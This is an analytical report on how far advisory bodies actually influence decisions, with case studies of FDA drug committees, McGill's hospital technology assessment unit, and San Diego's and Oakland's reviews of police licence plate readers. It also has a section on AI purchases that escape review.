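| Application | Committee vote | FDA decision |
|---|---|---|
| Truqap, for a type of prostate cancer | 7–1 in favour | Approved |
| Camizestrant, for a type of breast cancer | 6–3 against | Accelerated approval |
| Deramiocel, for heart disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 9–3 against | Rejected |
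| RP1, for advanced melanoma | 10–3 in favour | Accelerated approval |

Three of the four decisions matched the vote. A former FDA official who attended the meeting told McKenzie that Truqap was a fairly simple case (*First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). The agency might well have approved it without a meeting.

The melanoma drug RP1 looks like the best candidate for real influence. BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* reports that the FDA had already rejected it twice and that, days before the committee met, the agency's reviewers called the trial data "not interpretable". The committee supported the drug on 30 July, and the FDA (2026) approved it a week later. An agency's decision to follow a committee's vote is much stronger evidence of influence when the vote went against the agency's own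 reviewers.

But the FDA's leaders had also changed. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that the new leaders were already reversing Makary-era decisions, including on gene therapies for Huntington's disease and Hunter syndrome. They may have been ready to approve RP1 before the vote.

The camizestrant decision makes that explanation more plausible. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal* reported that FDA staff argued against the drug at the meeting. The committee agreed with them, but the agency approved the drug in September. Leaders inclined to approve cancer drugs would have produced both results without influence from either committee.

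The reviewers, the committee and the final decision all went against deramiocel. That counts as agreement, but the reasons may have differed. The committee had mostly discussed whether the therapy helps the heart. When the FDA rejected the therapy in November, it also accused the company, Capricor, of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). If those violations alone were enough for a rejection, the committee's vote made no difference to the result.

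### Bodies that get a public reply

The FDA does not usually explain why it has approved a drug that its advisory committee voted against. Craven describes an exception from 2021, when the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against almost unanimous advice and published a point-by-point answer to the committee's concerns. Some other advisory bodies routinely get replies to their advice.

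The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends safety changes, but it cannot impose them. By law, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the department and must give reasons for any refusal. The board itself then judges the response. It can close the recommendation and rate the response acceptable or unacceptable, accept an alternative that meets the same aim, or leave the recommendation open while work continues.

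The board's success rate depends on whether it counts open recommendations. If 60 of 100 recommendations have closed acceptably, 15 unacceptably and 25 remain open, the rate is 80% of closed recommendations but 60% of all recommendations. The higher figure overstates the board's success if the agencies it advises leave difficult recommendations open for years.

Meta's Oversight Board issues binding rulings on individual posts and also gives policy advice, which Meta can decline but has to answer in public. The board assesses for itself whether Meta has followed the advice, and separates changes that published information confirms from changes that Meta only reports. Meta sometimes replies that it already does what the board recommends. Counting such replies as implementation raises the acceptance rate, even though the advice led to no change if Meta is right.

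### Measures that come closer to influence

The simplest improvement is to record the decision-maker's position before the advice arrives, as in the psychology experiments. An organisation can ask a department for a dated draft decision, then compare it with the final one.

The FDA's briefing documents come close to such a draft, because staff publish their analysis shortly before the meeting. Replimune reported that 33.6% of patients responded to its melanoma drug RP1, for a median of 24.8 months. BioWorld's *Replimune faces FDA adcom on RP-1’s fate in melanoma* gives the staff's figures as 15.7% and 14.1 months. When the FDA approved the drug, it announced a response rate of 24% and a median duration of 14.1 months. The agency kept its staff's figure for duration but moved nearly halfway towards the company's figure for response rate. The comparison shows fairly precisely what changed after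 the staff's analysis, but it does not prove that the committee caused the change.

A department that knows its draft will be compared with the final version can include an unreasonable demand and drop it later to appear to have listened. The comparison also misses any improvements the department made before drafting because it expected hard questions.

Reversals are also informative if the evidence stays the same. Daval and colleagues found six drugs that lost a first committee vote and won a second, and the FDA approved all six. This may not show influence, because the companies could have returned with better data that persuaded both the committee and the agency. A reversal within days of a meeting, with no new trial and no change of leadership, would be far better evidence.

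As with purchase contracts, changes to the terms of a drug approval can show that advisers had influence. In an acceptance rate, the camizestrant vote counts as advice that the FDA rejected. But the agency required further studies to confirm the benefit, and the label calls for a heart test before treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Camizestrant Approved on ESR1 Blood Test* (2026). The committee may have had some effect if an earlier draft of the approval lacked these terms, but it probably had none if the draft already included them.

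Advice can also change what the applicant does. After the July meeting, Capricor stopped seeking approval of deramiocel for heart disease and asked for approval to treat loss of arm function instead, which committee members had discussed more favourably. BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* describes the change. The FDA still rejected the application, and comparing only the vote with the rejection would not reveal that Capricor had changed its request.

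The most convincing evidence of influence would come from comparing reviewed cases with similar ones that never went to the advisers. The FDA's unreferred drugs are a poor comparison group, because the agency tends to call a meeting when an application raises a difficult question. An organisation that refers cases by a fixed rule allows a better comparison. Suppose every purchase above £100,000 goes to a board. Purchases of £95,000 and £105,000 should be much alike, so a clear difference in their contract terms would suggest that review matters. The comparison fails if departments split large purchases to stay below the limit, which would show up as a suspicious number of contracts at £99,000.

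Referral by lottery would avoid that problem. A board that can review only half of the borderline cases could choose them at random and compare their outcomes with those of the other half. The comparison would need a fair number of cases, and departments would have to accept that chance decides who faces a review.

Where advisers vote on everything, close votes offer another comparison. Drugs that win by 7–6 probably resemble drugs that lose by 6–7, so the quality of the evidence could not easily explain a large difference in their approval rates. This comparison would measure only the effect of a bare majority. A unanimous vote may well carry more weight, since Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was less likely to go against a committee whose members agreed.

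## Hospital units that advise on buying medical technology

The McGill University Health Centre (MUHC), a group of teaching hospitals in Montreal, created a Technology Assessment Unit in 2001 to advise it on which equipment, drugs and procedures to pay for. The unit carries out health technology assessment, which means bringing together the evidence on a treatment's effectiveness, risks and cost. It has no power to buy technology or to stop others from buying it, but the hospital has refused or restricted many technologies in line with its advice. The unit's records also show, case by case, where its advice had no effect.

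### From a request to a decision

Most assessments start because someone in charge has a decision to make. McGregor (2012) found in *The Impact of Reports of the Technology Assessment Unit* that hospital managers or senior clinicians had requested 85% of the unit's reports. Requesters fill in a standard form. Before accepting a request, the unit considers whether the answer would noticeably affect care or the budget, and whether it can produce a sound answer in time. It delivered 64% of its reports within six months of the request.

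At the McGill University Health Centre (MUHC), the Technology Assessment Unit's professional staff review the published research and work out what a technology would cost there. A separate policy committee then writes the recommendation. *Technology Assessment Unit Policy Committee Guidelines* (2015) sets out the committee's membership. The hospital's director general nominates the chair, and five bodies each nominate a permanent member: the patients' committee, the nurses, the doctors and dentists, the other health professionals and the administration. The unit can add up to four specialists in subjects such as pharmacy or health economics. For each study, one or two people from the department most affected also join. They can vote, and the committee does not normally approve a final recommendation when they are absent.

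Quebec law forbids the hospital to run a deficit, so the money for a new device has to come out of some other service, and nobody can say in advance which one. The staff therefore often express the device's cost as the number of acute beds the hospital would have to close for a year to pay for it.

In 2022 the Technology Assessment Unit of the McGill University Health Centre (MUHC) assessed CardioMEMS, a sensor that doctors implant in people with heart failure to monitor pressure in the artery to the lungs remotely. The unit's *Recommendation checklist* (2022) gives the cost of the device as $17,500 per patient (Canadian dollars throughout). The staff combined two trials and estimated that the sensor would prevent 28% of hospital stays for heart failure. Those stays cost McGill $9,878 per patient, so the sensor would save 0.28 × $9,878, or about $2,766, leaving a net added cost of $14,734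 per patient. The staff also had doubts about the more favourable trial, because a nurse working for the sponsor had given medical recommendations for 180 of the 270 patients in the treatment group.

Ten committee members and two guests, an associate director of finance and a senior physician, then rated the importance of 23 criteria, including safety, net cost and local expertise. The unit had described this method in *A Framework for Aiding the Translation of Scientific Evidence into Policy* (2019). The method produces no score, but the committee should approve a technology only if the findings are favourable on most of the criteria members consider important. Before the meeting, seven of the 12 wanted to approve the sensor for a trial period and five wanted to refuse it. At the meeting they discussed the weak evidence, the price and whether patients would take a reading every day. The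 committee agreed on "not approved", with a possible review after three years.

The unit sends each finished report to the hospital's administration and publishes it on the web. The administration then decides.

### Three evaluations of the same unit

The unit made regular evaluation of its impact a condition of its existence. The first published results appeared in a 2005 paper by Maurice McGregor, who chaired the policy committee, and James Brophy, then the unit's director. McGregor wrote two later reviews.

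| Evaluation | Coverage | Adopted by the hospital | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16 reports | All 16 | About $3 million a year |
| 2008 | 27 reports, January 2002 to June 2007 | 25 reports | $12.7 million in total |
| 2012 | 63 recommendations in 49 reports, 2002 to 2011 | 45 recommendations (71%) | $9.84 million in total, about $1.14 million a year from 2004 |

The total for ten years is smaller than the total for the first five and a half, so the evaluations did not measure the same thing. The 2012 review counted individual recommendations, which revealed failures within reports that the hospital had broadly accepted. McGregor also changed the verdict on some of the early reports. In *Impact of TAU reports*, McGregor (2008) had counted the advice on implantable defibrillators and on a type of pacemaker as fully adopted, with savings of $594,000 and $90,000 respectively.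 The 2012 review lists both as not carried out and credits them with no savings.

The 71% figure is uncertain because the 2012 review's text counts 45 of 63 recommendations as accepted, while its table marks 49 of 64, or 77%. Either figure suggests that the hospital usually acted in line with the advice, but the perfect record reported in 2005 did not last.

McGregor attributes the high rate partly to timing and to managers having asked for most of the advice. Both explanations are plausible, although neither review compares acceptance rates for requested and unrequested reports. Managers may also ask for advice mainly when they are undecided, which would make them easier to persuade whatever the quality of the report.

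### Drug-eluting stents

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a coronary artery open after a cardiologist has widened it. Drug-eluting stents also release a drug that makes the artery less likely to narrow again. In July 2003 the committee concluded that they worked and would spare about 10% of patients a repeat procedure, but that they were not worth the extra money for everyone. The hospital accepted its advice to reserve them for patients at increased risk of renarrowing and to require two cardiologists to approve each use.

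The restriction still held in 2011, when 34% of the stents used at McGill were drug-eluting, compared with 47% at Quebec's other university hospitals, where the rates ranged from 45% to 50%. At 47%, McGill would have used 947 drug-eluting stents instead of 694. Each cost $646 more than an ordinary stent, so the extra 253 would have added about $163,000 to that year's bill.

This comparison is better evidence of the unit's influence than most of its other evidence, because it shows what similar hospitals did over the same period. It is not proof, since McGill's cardiologists may have been more cautious to begin with. By 2011 the restriction was the heart laboratory's own policy and was under pressure, and the unit produced a second report supporting the restriction. McGregor claimed no saving for that report because the laboratory was already following the policy it recommended.

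The reviews differ on who saved money. In 2008 McGregor credited the stent advice with saving $4.14 million, almost a third of the unit's total. The 2012 review says that the province had reimbursed hospitals for these stents since 2003. The saving, which McGregor now put at about $400,000 a year, had therefore gone to Quebec's health system, and the hospital had saved nothing. The cardiologists kept to the restriction anyway, which suggests that they found the argument convincing.

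### Advice that nobody carried out

The hospital rarely rejected the committee's advice openly. The clearest case concerned a device that protects staff from needle injuries when they insert intravenous lines. The committee advised in 2002 that the device was not worth buying for general use, and the hospital agreed. When the committee repeated the advice in 2006, the administration rejected it and funded the device. It cited the importance of the decision and Ontario's adoption of the device in all its hospitals. The 2012 review adds the legal reason that a court might consider the device standard care because so many hospitals now used it. McGregor did not object, and wrote in 2008 that the unit's recommendations were "no more than advice".

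More often, a recommendation lapsed without the hospital accepting or rejecting it. According to the 2012 review, the most common reason was that nobody had established who was responsible for carrying it out.

In 2005 the unit assessed a therapy that applies suction to wounds to help them heal. It found too little evidence to justify wider use, and recommended that the surgeons already using the therapy take part in a study of whether it worked. But the supplier had offered a lower price to hospitals that bought before a certain date, and McGill had already bought some of the machines. Several surgical divisions were using them, and most users were convinced they helped. No one in the administration acted to prevent further purchases or rentals, and no one sent the report to the head of surgery or to the surgeons who ordered the treatment. Use went up the following year.

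The committee accepted that implantable defibrillators, which can restart a failing heart, saved lives, but it worried about what the hospital would have to give up to pay for them. In 2003 it recommended that the hospital urgently ask the government for special funding, limit preventive use to 25 additional patients a year until the money came, and clearly accept responsibility for rationing. The hospital never formally responded, and implants rose from 23 in 2003 to 100 in 2006 and 245 in 2011. The hospital also did little to enforce the committee's advice against using the pacemakers routinely, and those implants rose from 10 a year to 97.

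The number of lapsed recommendations differs between parts of the 2012 review. The summary mentions six reports. The results section lists seven recommendations from five reports, and the discussion adds an eighth from a sixth report, on replacement heart valves. However, the review's table marks three of these eight as accepted and five as not accepted. Those five are the clearest failures, and all of them come from the reports on defibrillators, pacemakers and wound therapy.

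In these three reports, the committee recommended something harder to carry out than a refusal to buy. When it advised against a costly new method of removing tonsils, the hospital only had to go without the equipment. With a limit of 25 extra defibrillators, someone has to keep count and tell a cardiologist that the twenty-sixth patient cannot have one. The committee evidently saw this difficulty, since it asked the hospital to accept responsibility for rationing, but that recommendation lapsed along with the others.

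Ignoring the advice did not always turn out badly for patients. In 2010 the unit reviewed wound therapy again and found enough evidence for wider use, at least for leg wounds in people with diabetes. New evidence also favoured the pacemakers. But the hospital had paid for treatments for several years without knowing their value, and the surgeons had not done the study that might have answered the question sooner.

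McGregor proposed a simple remedy, which was to name three sets of people in every report:

- the hospital authority that asked for it
- the senior administrators and clinicians who must accept or reject it
- the individuals who will carry it out.

A defibrillator report in this form might have named the head of cardiology as the person who had to answer and the manager of the implant laboratory as the person who kept the count. The committee's 2015 guidelines partly adopt this idea by making the administrator and the department chief named in the report responsible for both accepting and implementing the recommendations.

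The MUHC Technology Assessment Unit's later results look better. Its current list of reports gives an implementation rate of 91% for the technologies the unit could evaluate. The unit also says that the hospital collects data inconsistently after adopting a technology, particularly one approved only for evaluation. The improvement is consistent with the view that naming people helps, but does not establish it. The rate excludes every technology the unit could not evaluate, and advice may well have lapsed more often for those.

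### How much the unit can take credit for

McGregor chaired the committee he was reviewing. Two of the unit's staff and a hospital administrator checked his savings estimates, but the administrator also sat on the committee. The reviews are unusually frank about failures for self-assessments, and McGregor withdrew some of his earlier claims, but the unit was still judging its own work.

A recommendation counted as accepted if the hospital's policy was consistent with it, but several accepted recommendations probably had no influence. McGregor reports that the hospital would probably have restricted an implant for brain tumours even without the unit's report. The unit advised against gastric bands for obesity, but the hospital's reason for not using them was that patients would have had to pay for them. The radiology department had already asked for more posts when the unit recommended that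 it do so.

In other cases, the people who ran the service gave the unit credit. A pharmacy manager said the unit's report had led McGill to start using a newer type of blood thinner sooner. The head of one dialysis service wrote that there was "no question" the advice on an anaemia drug had affected hospital policy. These are recollections, and people who helped prepare a report may remember it favourably, but they at least bear on what the hospital would have done otherwise.

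The savings estimates assume that without the unit the hospital would have approved every technology. This assumption matters most for the largest item, stem cell transplants from unrelated donors. In 2005 the transplant programme wanted to treat 20 more patients a year at a cost of $1.9 million. The committee agreed that the treatment worked but advised the hospital to wait for government funding. The hospital waited 18 months, and McGregor counted $2.85 million as saved, 29% of the ten-year total. The 2008 review notes that patients the programme could not treat were referred to other hospitals, so those hospitals probably bore much of the cost.

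McGregor estimated the saving more carefully for a severe sepsis drug that cost about $10,000 per patient. The unit had estimated that up to 120 patients a year might receive it, and assuming that all of them would have would put the annual saving at more than $1 million. Instead, McGregor compared McGill with a Montreal hospital of similar size, which gave the drug to 27 patients in 2006 while McGill gave it to seven. The difference of 20 patients was worth $200,000, but McGregor counted only half of that because McGill's intensive care doctors were already cautious about the drug.

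The unit's budget averaged $299,342 a year, or about $3 million over the decade. It would have covered this cost if its advice had caused about 30% of the $9.84 million in savings. That seems likely but not certain, especially as $621,000 of the total was staff time that the hospital used to treat more patients, which did not reduce its spending. Neither review measured whether the unit helped get the most health from a fixed sum, although McGregor argues that this was its purpose and that savings are therefore the wrong test.

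### Other hospital units

Hospitals elsewhere report similar rates of agreement. *Effects and repercussions of local/hospital-based health technology assessment (HTA)*, a systematic review, includes a 2006 study of CEDIT, which advises the public hospitals of Paris. Researchers used interviews and a survey to trace the effects of 13 of its recommendations. They concluded that ten had affected whether hospitals introduced the technology and one had not. They could not assess the other two. Interviewees respected CEDIT's science, but cost was their main criterion when they based a decision on its work.

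The Paris result therefore provides some support for McGill's, although it is based on only 13 recommendations. The review adds less independent support than it might seem to, because one of its findings is McGill's own figure of 45 out of 63, which a reader of both documents could easily count twice.

A second Quebec unit, in Sherbrooke, known by its French initials UETMIS, has also been evaluated. *Impact of Health Technology Assessment Reports on Hospital Decision Makers* (2018) covers every report from December 2003 to March 2013. Its researchers approached the managers who had requested each report and examined why some recommendations were never implemented. Those managers are well placed to know what happened after each report, but they have some reason to say that a report they asked for was useful. The method also misses purchases that nobody referred to the unit.

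### Features that may not carry over to AI

Hospital technologies change slowly enough for advice to stay useful. The McGill unit reported on drug-eluting stents in 2003 and did not need to revisit their use until 2011. An AI supplier can replace the model behind a product in an afternoon, so a report that took six months might describe a system the hospital no longer has.

The unit could also rely on other people's trials, which measured outcomes that doctors already agreed on, such as repeat operations or days in intensive care. There is much less evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a review of 27 papers that found the evidence on their risks thin compared with how widely American doctors have adopted them. Buyers may not look for such evidence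 anyway. When Ontario's purchasing agency selected scribes for clinicians, accuracy, security and bias counted for little in the scoring, according to an audit summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). The institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI’s Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada’s Commercialization Opportunity* reports that all 20 products the agency evaluated gave some incorrect medical information.

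The use of AI is also harder to control than the use of medical devices, because an employee can open a free chatbot in a browser, while a cardiologist can only implant a stent that the hospital has bought. The same Ontario audit put the usage rate of approved AI tools in the public service at about 6%, compared with 94% for unapproved generative AI websites. A unit that reviews purchases would miss nearly all of the unapproved use.

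The McGill unit has now done its own assessment of AI scribes. It found the evidence promising but unsettled and no product clearly better than the rest, so it recommended a limited trial at the hospital before wider use. This is sensible advice for a product that changes quickly, but its value depends on the hospital collecting results and acting on them, which McGill has often failed to do after a conditional approval. The trial needs a named person to run it and another who has agreed in advance to decide what happens when it ends.

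## City technology purchases: which ones are reviewed and what officials do with the advice

A city board can only advise on purchases it hears about, and many AI tools reach city staff without going through review. Even when a board reviews a purchase, officials may go ahead against its advice. San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board objected to police licence plate readers in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and each time the city council kept them. The council ended their use in November 2026, mainly for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the board. The board had a clearer effect on the rules the police followed while the readers were in use.

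### How AI arrives without review

Johnson and colleagues traced these routes in seven US cities. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 city employees, mostly from IT and innovation departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked each person to walk through an example AI purchase, sorted the answers into themes and checked them against the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. They found the cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. The interviews show which routes exist, but not how much AI the cities acquire through each.

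A large purchase normally involves a request for proposals, scoring and a negotiated contract, and in some cities a council vote. Employees described several ways around these steps:

- Staff can use a government purchasing card for anything below a set price, which may cover a monthly subscription.
- Free online services such as ChatGPT involve no payment at all.
- Universities, foundations and companies donate tools. The software company Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology.
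- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.

Suppliers can also add AI features to a product the city already uses, so the federal purchasing memorandum's advice to ask for notice of such changes is useful for cities too.

Under a cost threshold, reviewers see expensive purchases and the department handles cheap ones itself. One procurement director described thresholds as a way to "triage risk", using price as the measure. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, though it may be a fair one for school buses. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool, which a reviewer who sees only large contracts would never come across. The tool could have passed residents' information to the supplier, which might then have used it to improve its models.

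Whether a purchase is reviewed also depends on how much freedom the city gives its departments. In one city, departments such as the police and the schools had long run their own affairs and did not have to consult IT before buying technology. An IT director there said it was hard to find out about smaller purchases before they happened. In another city, everyone had to open a ticket with IT before buying software. A third city sent even donated tools through central review, because they still come with a contract.

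Reviewers did not always ask the most useful questions. IT staff usually checked security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, but tended to assume that the software worked as intended. One team that bought a chatbot never discussed with the vendor the risk that it would give people wrong information.

A surveillance ordinance requires review of technology based on what it does, regardless of price. San Diego has such an ordinance, and its records show what a board can achieve when purchases must go through it.

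### San Diego's surveillance ordinance

San Diego passed its ordinance after a purchase that the city had not thought of as surveillance. About ten years ago it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which its sustainability department promoted as a source of data on traffic and parking. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the campaign group PANA republished, reports that the police took more than a year to realise that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. In 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. Residents protested, and the whole system was shut off in 2020.

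The TRUST ordinance followed in 2022. It covers software and devices that collect, analyse or share information such as images and locations, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025). Before a department, including the police, uses a new technology of this kind, the Privacy Advisory Board must review it and the council decides whether to approve it. The department must then report on it every year. The board's members are volunteers, some with legal or cybersecurity expertise.

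Such a broad definition covers so many technologies that a board of volunteers can hardly study each one closely. StateScoop reported that more than 300 technologies already in use needed review, and that the council had extended the original one-year deadline to September 2026. In February 2026 a police lieutenant, Kellington, asked for a review of 54 police technologies at once (*Notification and Privacy Advisory Board Scheduling Request*, 2026). The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026) show that in April other departments still had about two dozen more to present.

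### Advice to stop and a vote to continue

In 2023 San Diego police proposed new streetlight cameras with plate readers from Flock Safety. The readers photograph passing vehicles and store the plates, times and places in a searchable database. The city's privacy board recommended against the purchase, the local news site OB Rag reported in *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). But the council approved the readers by 6 votes to 3, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025).

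The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board was milder in April 2025, when it considered the police department's annual report on all its surveillance technologies. In *San Diego Police Department’s 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), the board criticised the department's inconsistent performance measures but recommended that the council approve the report with modifications.

That autumn the license plate readers faced their first separate review. According to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, a notice on the city's news site, the council had made their continued use depend on approval at several meetings, including the board's. By that description, the board had something close to the power to approve them. But the city called the readers "highly effective" before the board had met, and it later kept them running without the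 board's approval.

On 5 November 2025, in *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using the readers until the police had done four things:

- obtained Flock's written word that it had followed the city's policy, had suffered no data breaches and had shared nothing beyond what the police had already reported
- begun regular checks on Flock, including reading its outside audit reports
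- summarised residents' complaints and answered them
- written down which tasks belonged to the police and which to the city's IT department.

The police could have done all of this without removing any cameras, so the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board seems to have advised stopping mainly to press for better oversight. In another version of the memo, apparently a draft with the same date and reference number, the board recommended that the council approve the readers on condition that the annual report be changed. A researcher calculating an acceptance rate would count the council's later approval as accepting this version and rejecting the other, although the board wanted changes in both.

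The board had much better evidence on how the police ran the system than on whether it was worth having. Under the ordinance, the board considers each year whether a technology's benefits outweigh its costs, and it found this the hardest question to answer because it lacked historical data. For example, the police reported that the readers had helped with 11 homicide cases, but did not report how many homicides the city had in a year. The board could be more specific about oversight, noting that nobody in the city seemed to be reading Flock's audits and that the audit report Flock had provided did not cover privacy.

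A week later the council's public safety committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. On 9 December, after nearly six hours of comment and discussion, the full council approved 52 of the 54 police technologies unanimously. It approved the other two by split votes, the streetlight cameras by 6–2 and the plate readers by 5–3. Most members of the public who spoke had opposed the plate readers. The public broadcaster KPBS describes both decisions in *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025).

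### Changes to how the police used the readers

The board had more success in shaping the rules for using the readers. The police agreed to accept or consider most of its recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*. They had already made some changes before the council voted. OB Rag's *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025) lists weekly audits posted online among the steps the police took in response to the board. Times of San Diego (2025) reported that the police had worked with the board for months on auditing, public reporting and data rules. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board recognised "substantial improvements" in a companion memo on the policy for using the readers.

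This is fairly good evidence of influence. The police and the board disagreed about whether to keep using the readers, yet both said they had worked together to improve the rules. Some of the changes might have happened anyway, because other agencies had been able to search San Diego's data when the system was new, and that mistake gave the police their own reason to audit searches. "Accept or consider" also includes recommendations the police had only promised to think about. In April 2026 the board voted unanimously to reject continued use of the readers until the police had fully addressed its recommendations, so it evidently thought some had not been.

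The board also could not easily check what had happened to the data. The police said that Flock had left on a setting that let other California agencies search the system for about three weeks. KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) reported that the database had been open to federal and out-of-state agencies for months. The board asked Flock for a written assurance because it saw no practical way to confirm independently who had seen the data. A signed statement would have made it easier to hold Flock to account for a false answer, but the board would still have depended on the company to tell the truth.

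Better safeguards can also make a programme easier to defend. In December 2025 Raul Campillo, a council member who voted for the licence plate readers, argued that San Diego had one of the strongest policies on using them. By the following November the board had advised against the readers three times, but the police chief, Scott Wahl, still cited the board as one of the safeguards on them in an interview for ABC 10News' *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers*. The board's work on the rules may therefore have helped keep the readers in use for longer.

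### A contract that never reached the board

In December 2025, the same month as the council's vote, the police signed a contract for Flock Nova. The software combines information, such as emergency call records, video and evidence files, that officers would otherwise have to look up in several systems. The first year was free, and each later year would have cost $230,000. The board's chair, Tim Blood, learned of the contract only when Axios obtained it through a records request and published *Scoop* (2026).

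The police had not told the board about Nova because they considered it exempt. The city had added exemptions to the ordinance in 2024, including one for software that analyses data from surveillance technology it has already approved. At the board's April meeting, the city attorney gave a different reason, saying the agreement was only a trial and not a surveillance technology for the board to review. Nova was free and came from a supplier the city already used, so selecting purchases for review by price would probably have missed it too.

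The police never activated Nova, citing a lack of resources, so the missing review probably made no difference to residents. The rule still has a gap, because the board cannot challenge an exemption it does not know about. As with the FDA's falling referrals, an acceptance rate would not reflect this problem, because the board gave no advice on Nova for the council to accept or reject.

Blood did not dispute the decision on Nova. He asked the city attorney's office to discuss less clear-cut cases with board members, and the city to tell the board before signing such contracts. In Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight*, the city attorney's office replied that it gives legal advice and does not make the final decision on exemptions. The mayor's office said the city makes these decisions according to the ordinance. Blood's proposal would cost very little, but it would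 work only if the board received regular notice of what departments plan to buy, which the board also requested at the April meeting.

### Why the council changed its mind

In June 2026 a majority of the council still supported the readers. Four members wanted to end their use but could not find a fifth vote, and about $2 million for the system stayed in the budget.

Over the summer two men sued the city, claiming that its licence plate readers had led police to arrest them by mistake. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) then sued over privacy. In October Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, said that federal immigration raids had changed his mind. He still believed that the police used the readers responsibly, according to KPBS's *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support* (2026). His change gave opponents a majority,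 and on 21 October the council's budget committee voted unanimously to end the programme. The mayor, Todd Gloria, opposed this and could still have vetoed it, in which case the council would have needed six votes to override him.

The sixth vote came from Campillo, who withdrew his support after a reporter revealed on 12 November that police investigators had used the plate readers to follow one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom they suspected he was having a relationship. The mayor also promised not to use his veto. On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end police use of the readers, as KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reported. Four days later Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services.

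| Board's advice on the readers | What the council did next | What it did by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: reject the purchase | Approved it, 6–3 | |
| November 2025: stop use until the police make four changes | Approved continued use, 5–3 | |
| April 2026: reject continued use until the police fully address the recommendations | Kept the funding in June | Ended use, 7–0 |

By June the council had gone against the board all three times. By November the board had one apparent success, but it probably had little direct effect on that decision. Its advice had hardly changed in a year, and the council had declined to follow it twice in that time, whereas the lawsuits, the immigration raids and the internal investigation were new.

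Members who changed sides also gave other reasons. Whitburn cited immigration enforcement, and Campillo cited the police investigation. Two local reporters in KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* attributed the vote to the lawsuits, national publicity and a surge of public opposition. One described an election leaflet that falsely presented a candidate as a supporter of Flock. Whoever paid for it evidently thought that supporting the company would lose votes.

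The council also went further than the board had asked. The board would have let the police keep using the plate readers after making the changes it wanted, but the council banned plate readers from any supplier. At the same meeting, the council voted 5–2 to end the use of the streetlight cameras, which were apparently among the 53 other technologies the board had accepted in April.

Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026) reports that Santa Ana ended its plate reader contracts a day after San Diego's vote, Mountain View had ended its Flock contract in February, and Fullerton had switched its system off for six months. San Diego's board is unlikely to be the main cause, because several Californian cities turned against the same supplier in one year.

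The board may still deserve some credit. Its public meetings gave campaigners a place to argue their case, and dozens of people spoke at the April meeting, nearly all of them against the readers. Some council members also ended up close to the board's position. Marni von Wilpert, who missed the final vote, wanted to pause the readers until the city had a stronger oversight policy. But none of the members who switched credited the board in their published statements, so its influence is possible but unproven.

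The ordinance probably mattered more than the board's advice. It let the council withdraw its approval at a yearly review, which the council president only had to bring forward from December. Campaigners also deserve some credit, because their coalition formed during the fight over the first streetlight cameras.

The police had introduced audits on the board's advice, but these did not alert the council to the internal investigation. The police said they audited every search weekly and that investigators had not misused the system. If the auditors considered such searches legitimate, they had no reason to report them. When a council member asked why the police had not told the council that they could track people who were not suspected of a crime, Wahl said he did not know. Such audits can catch breaches of the rules, but they are much less likely to reveal that the rules allow something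 the council did not expect.

### Oakland's unsigned contract

Oakland also has a surveillance ordinance and an advisory board, the Privacy Advisory Commission. A city agency that wants a new surveillance technology must get a recommendation from the commission before the council votes on a policy for its use. As in San Diego, the council can ignore the recommendation.

In late 2025 the Oakland police asked for a two-year contract with Flock. Nearly 300 of the company's licence-plate readers were already running in the city, and the police wanted to add about 40 cameras that could pan and zoom. A resident's comment on the City of Oakland website says that the city's privacy experts rejected the contract in October. Briefly's news digest *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that two privacy commissioners resigned and that one of them sued over the police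 department's conduct. Oakland North (2025) reports that Brian Hofer, the commission's former chair, sued the city that November. Hofer alleged that the police had failed to follow their own rules for keeping out-of-state agencies away from the data.

The contract also stalled in a council committee that month, after hundreds of people spoke against Flock. A different committee then revived it by voting to bypass the usual legislative procedure, according to Mukherjee's *Despite ICE concerns, Oakland revives possible $2 million deal for surveillance cameras*. In December the full council approved it 7 to 1, as KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reported. The council also waived competitive bidding for the contract, which was worth up to $2,252,500.

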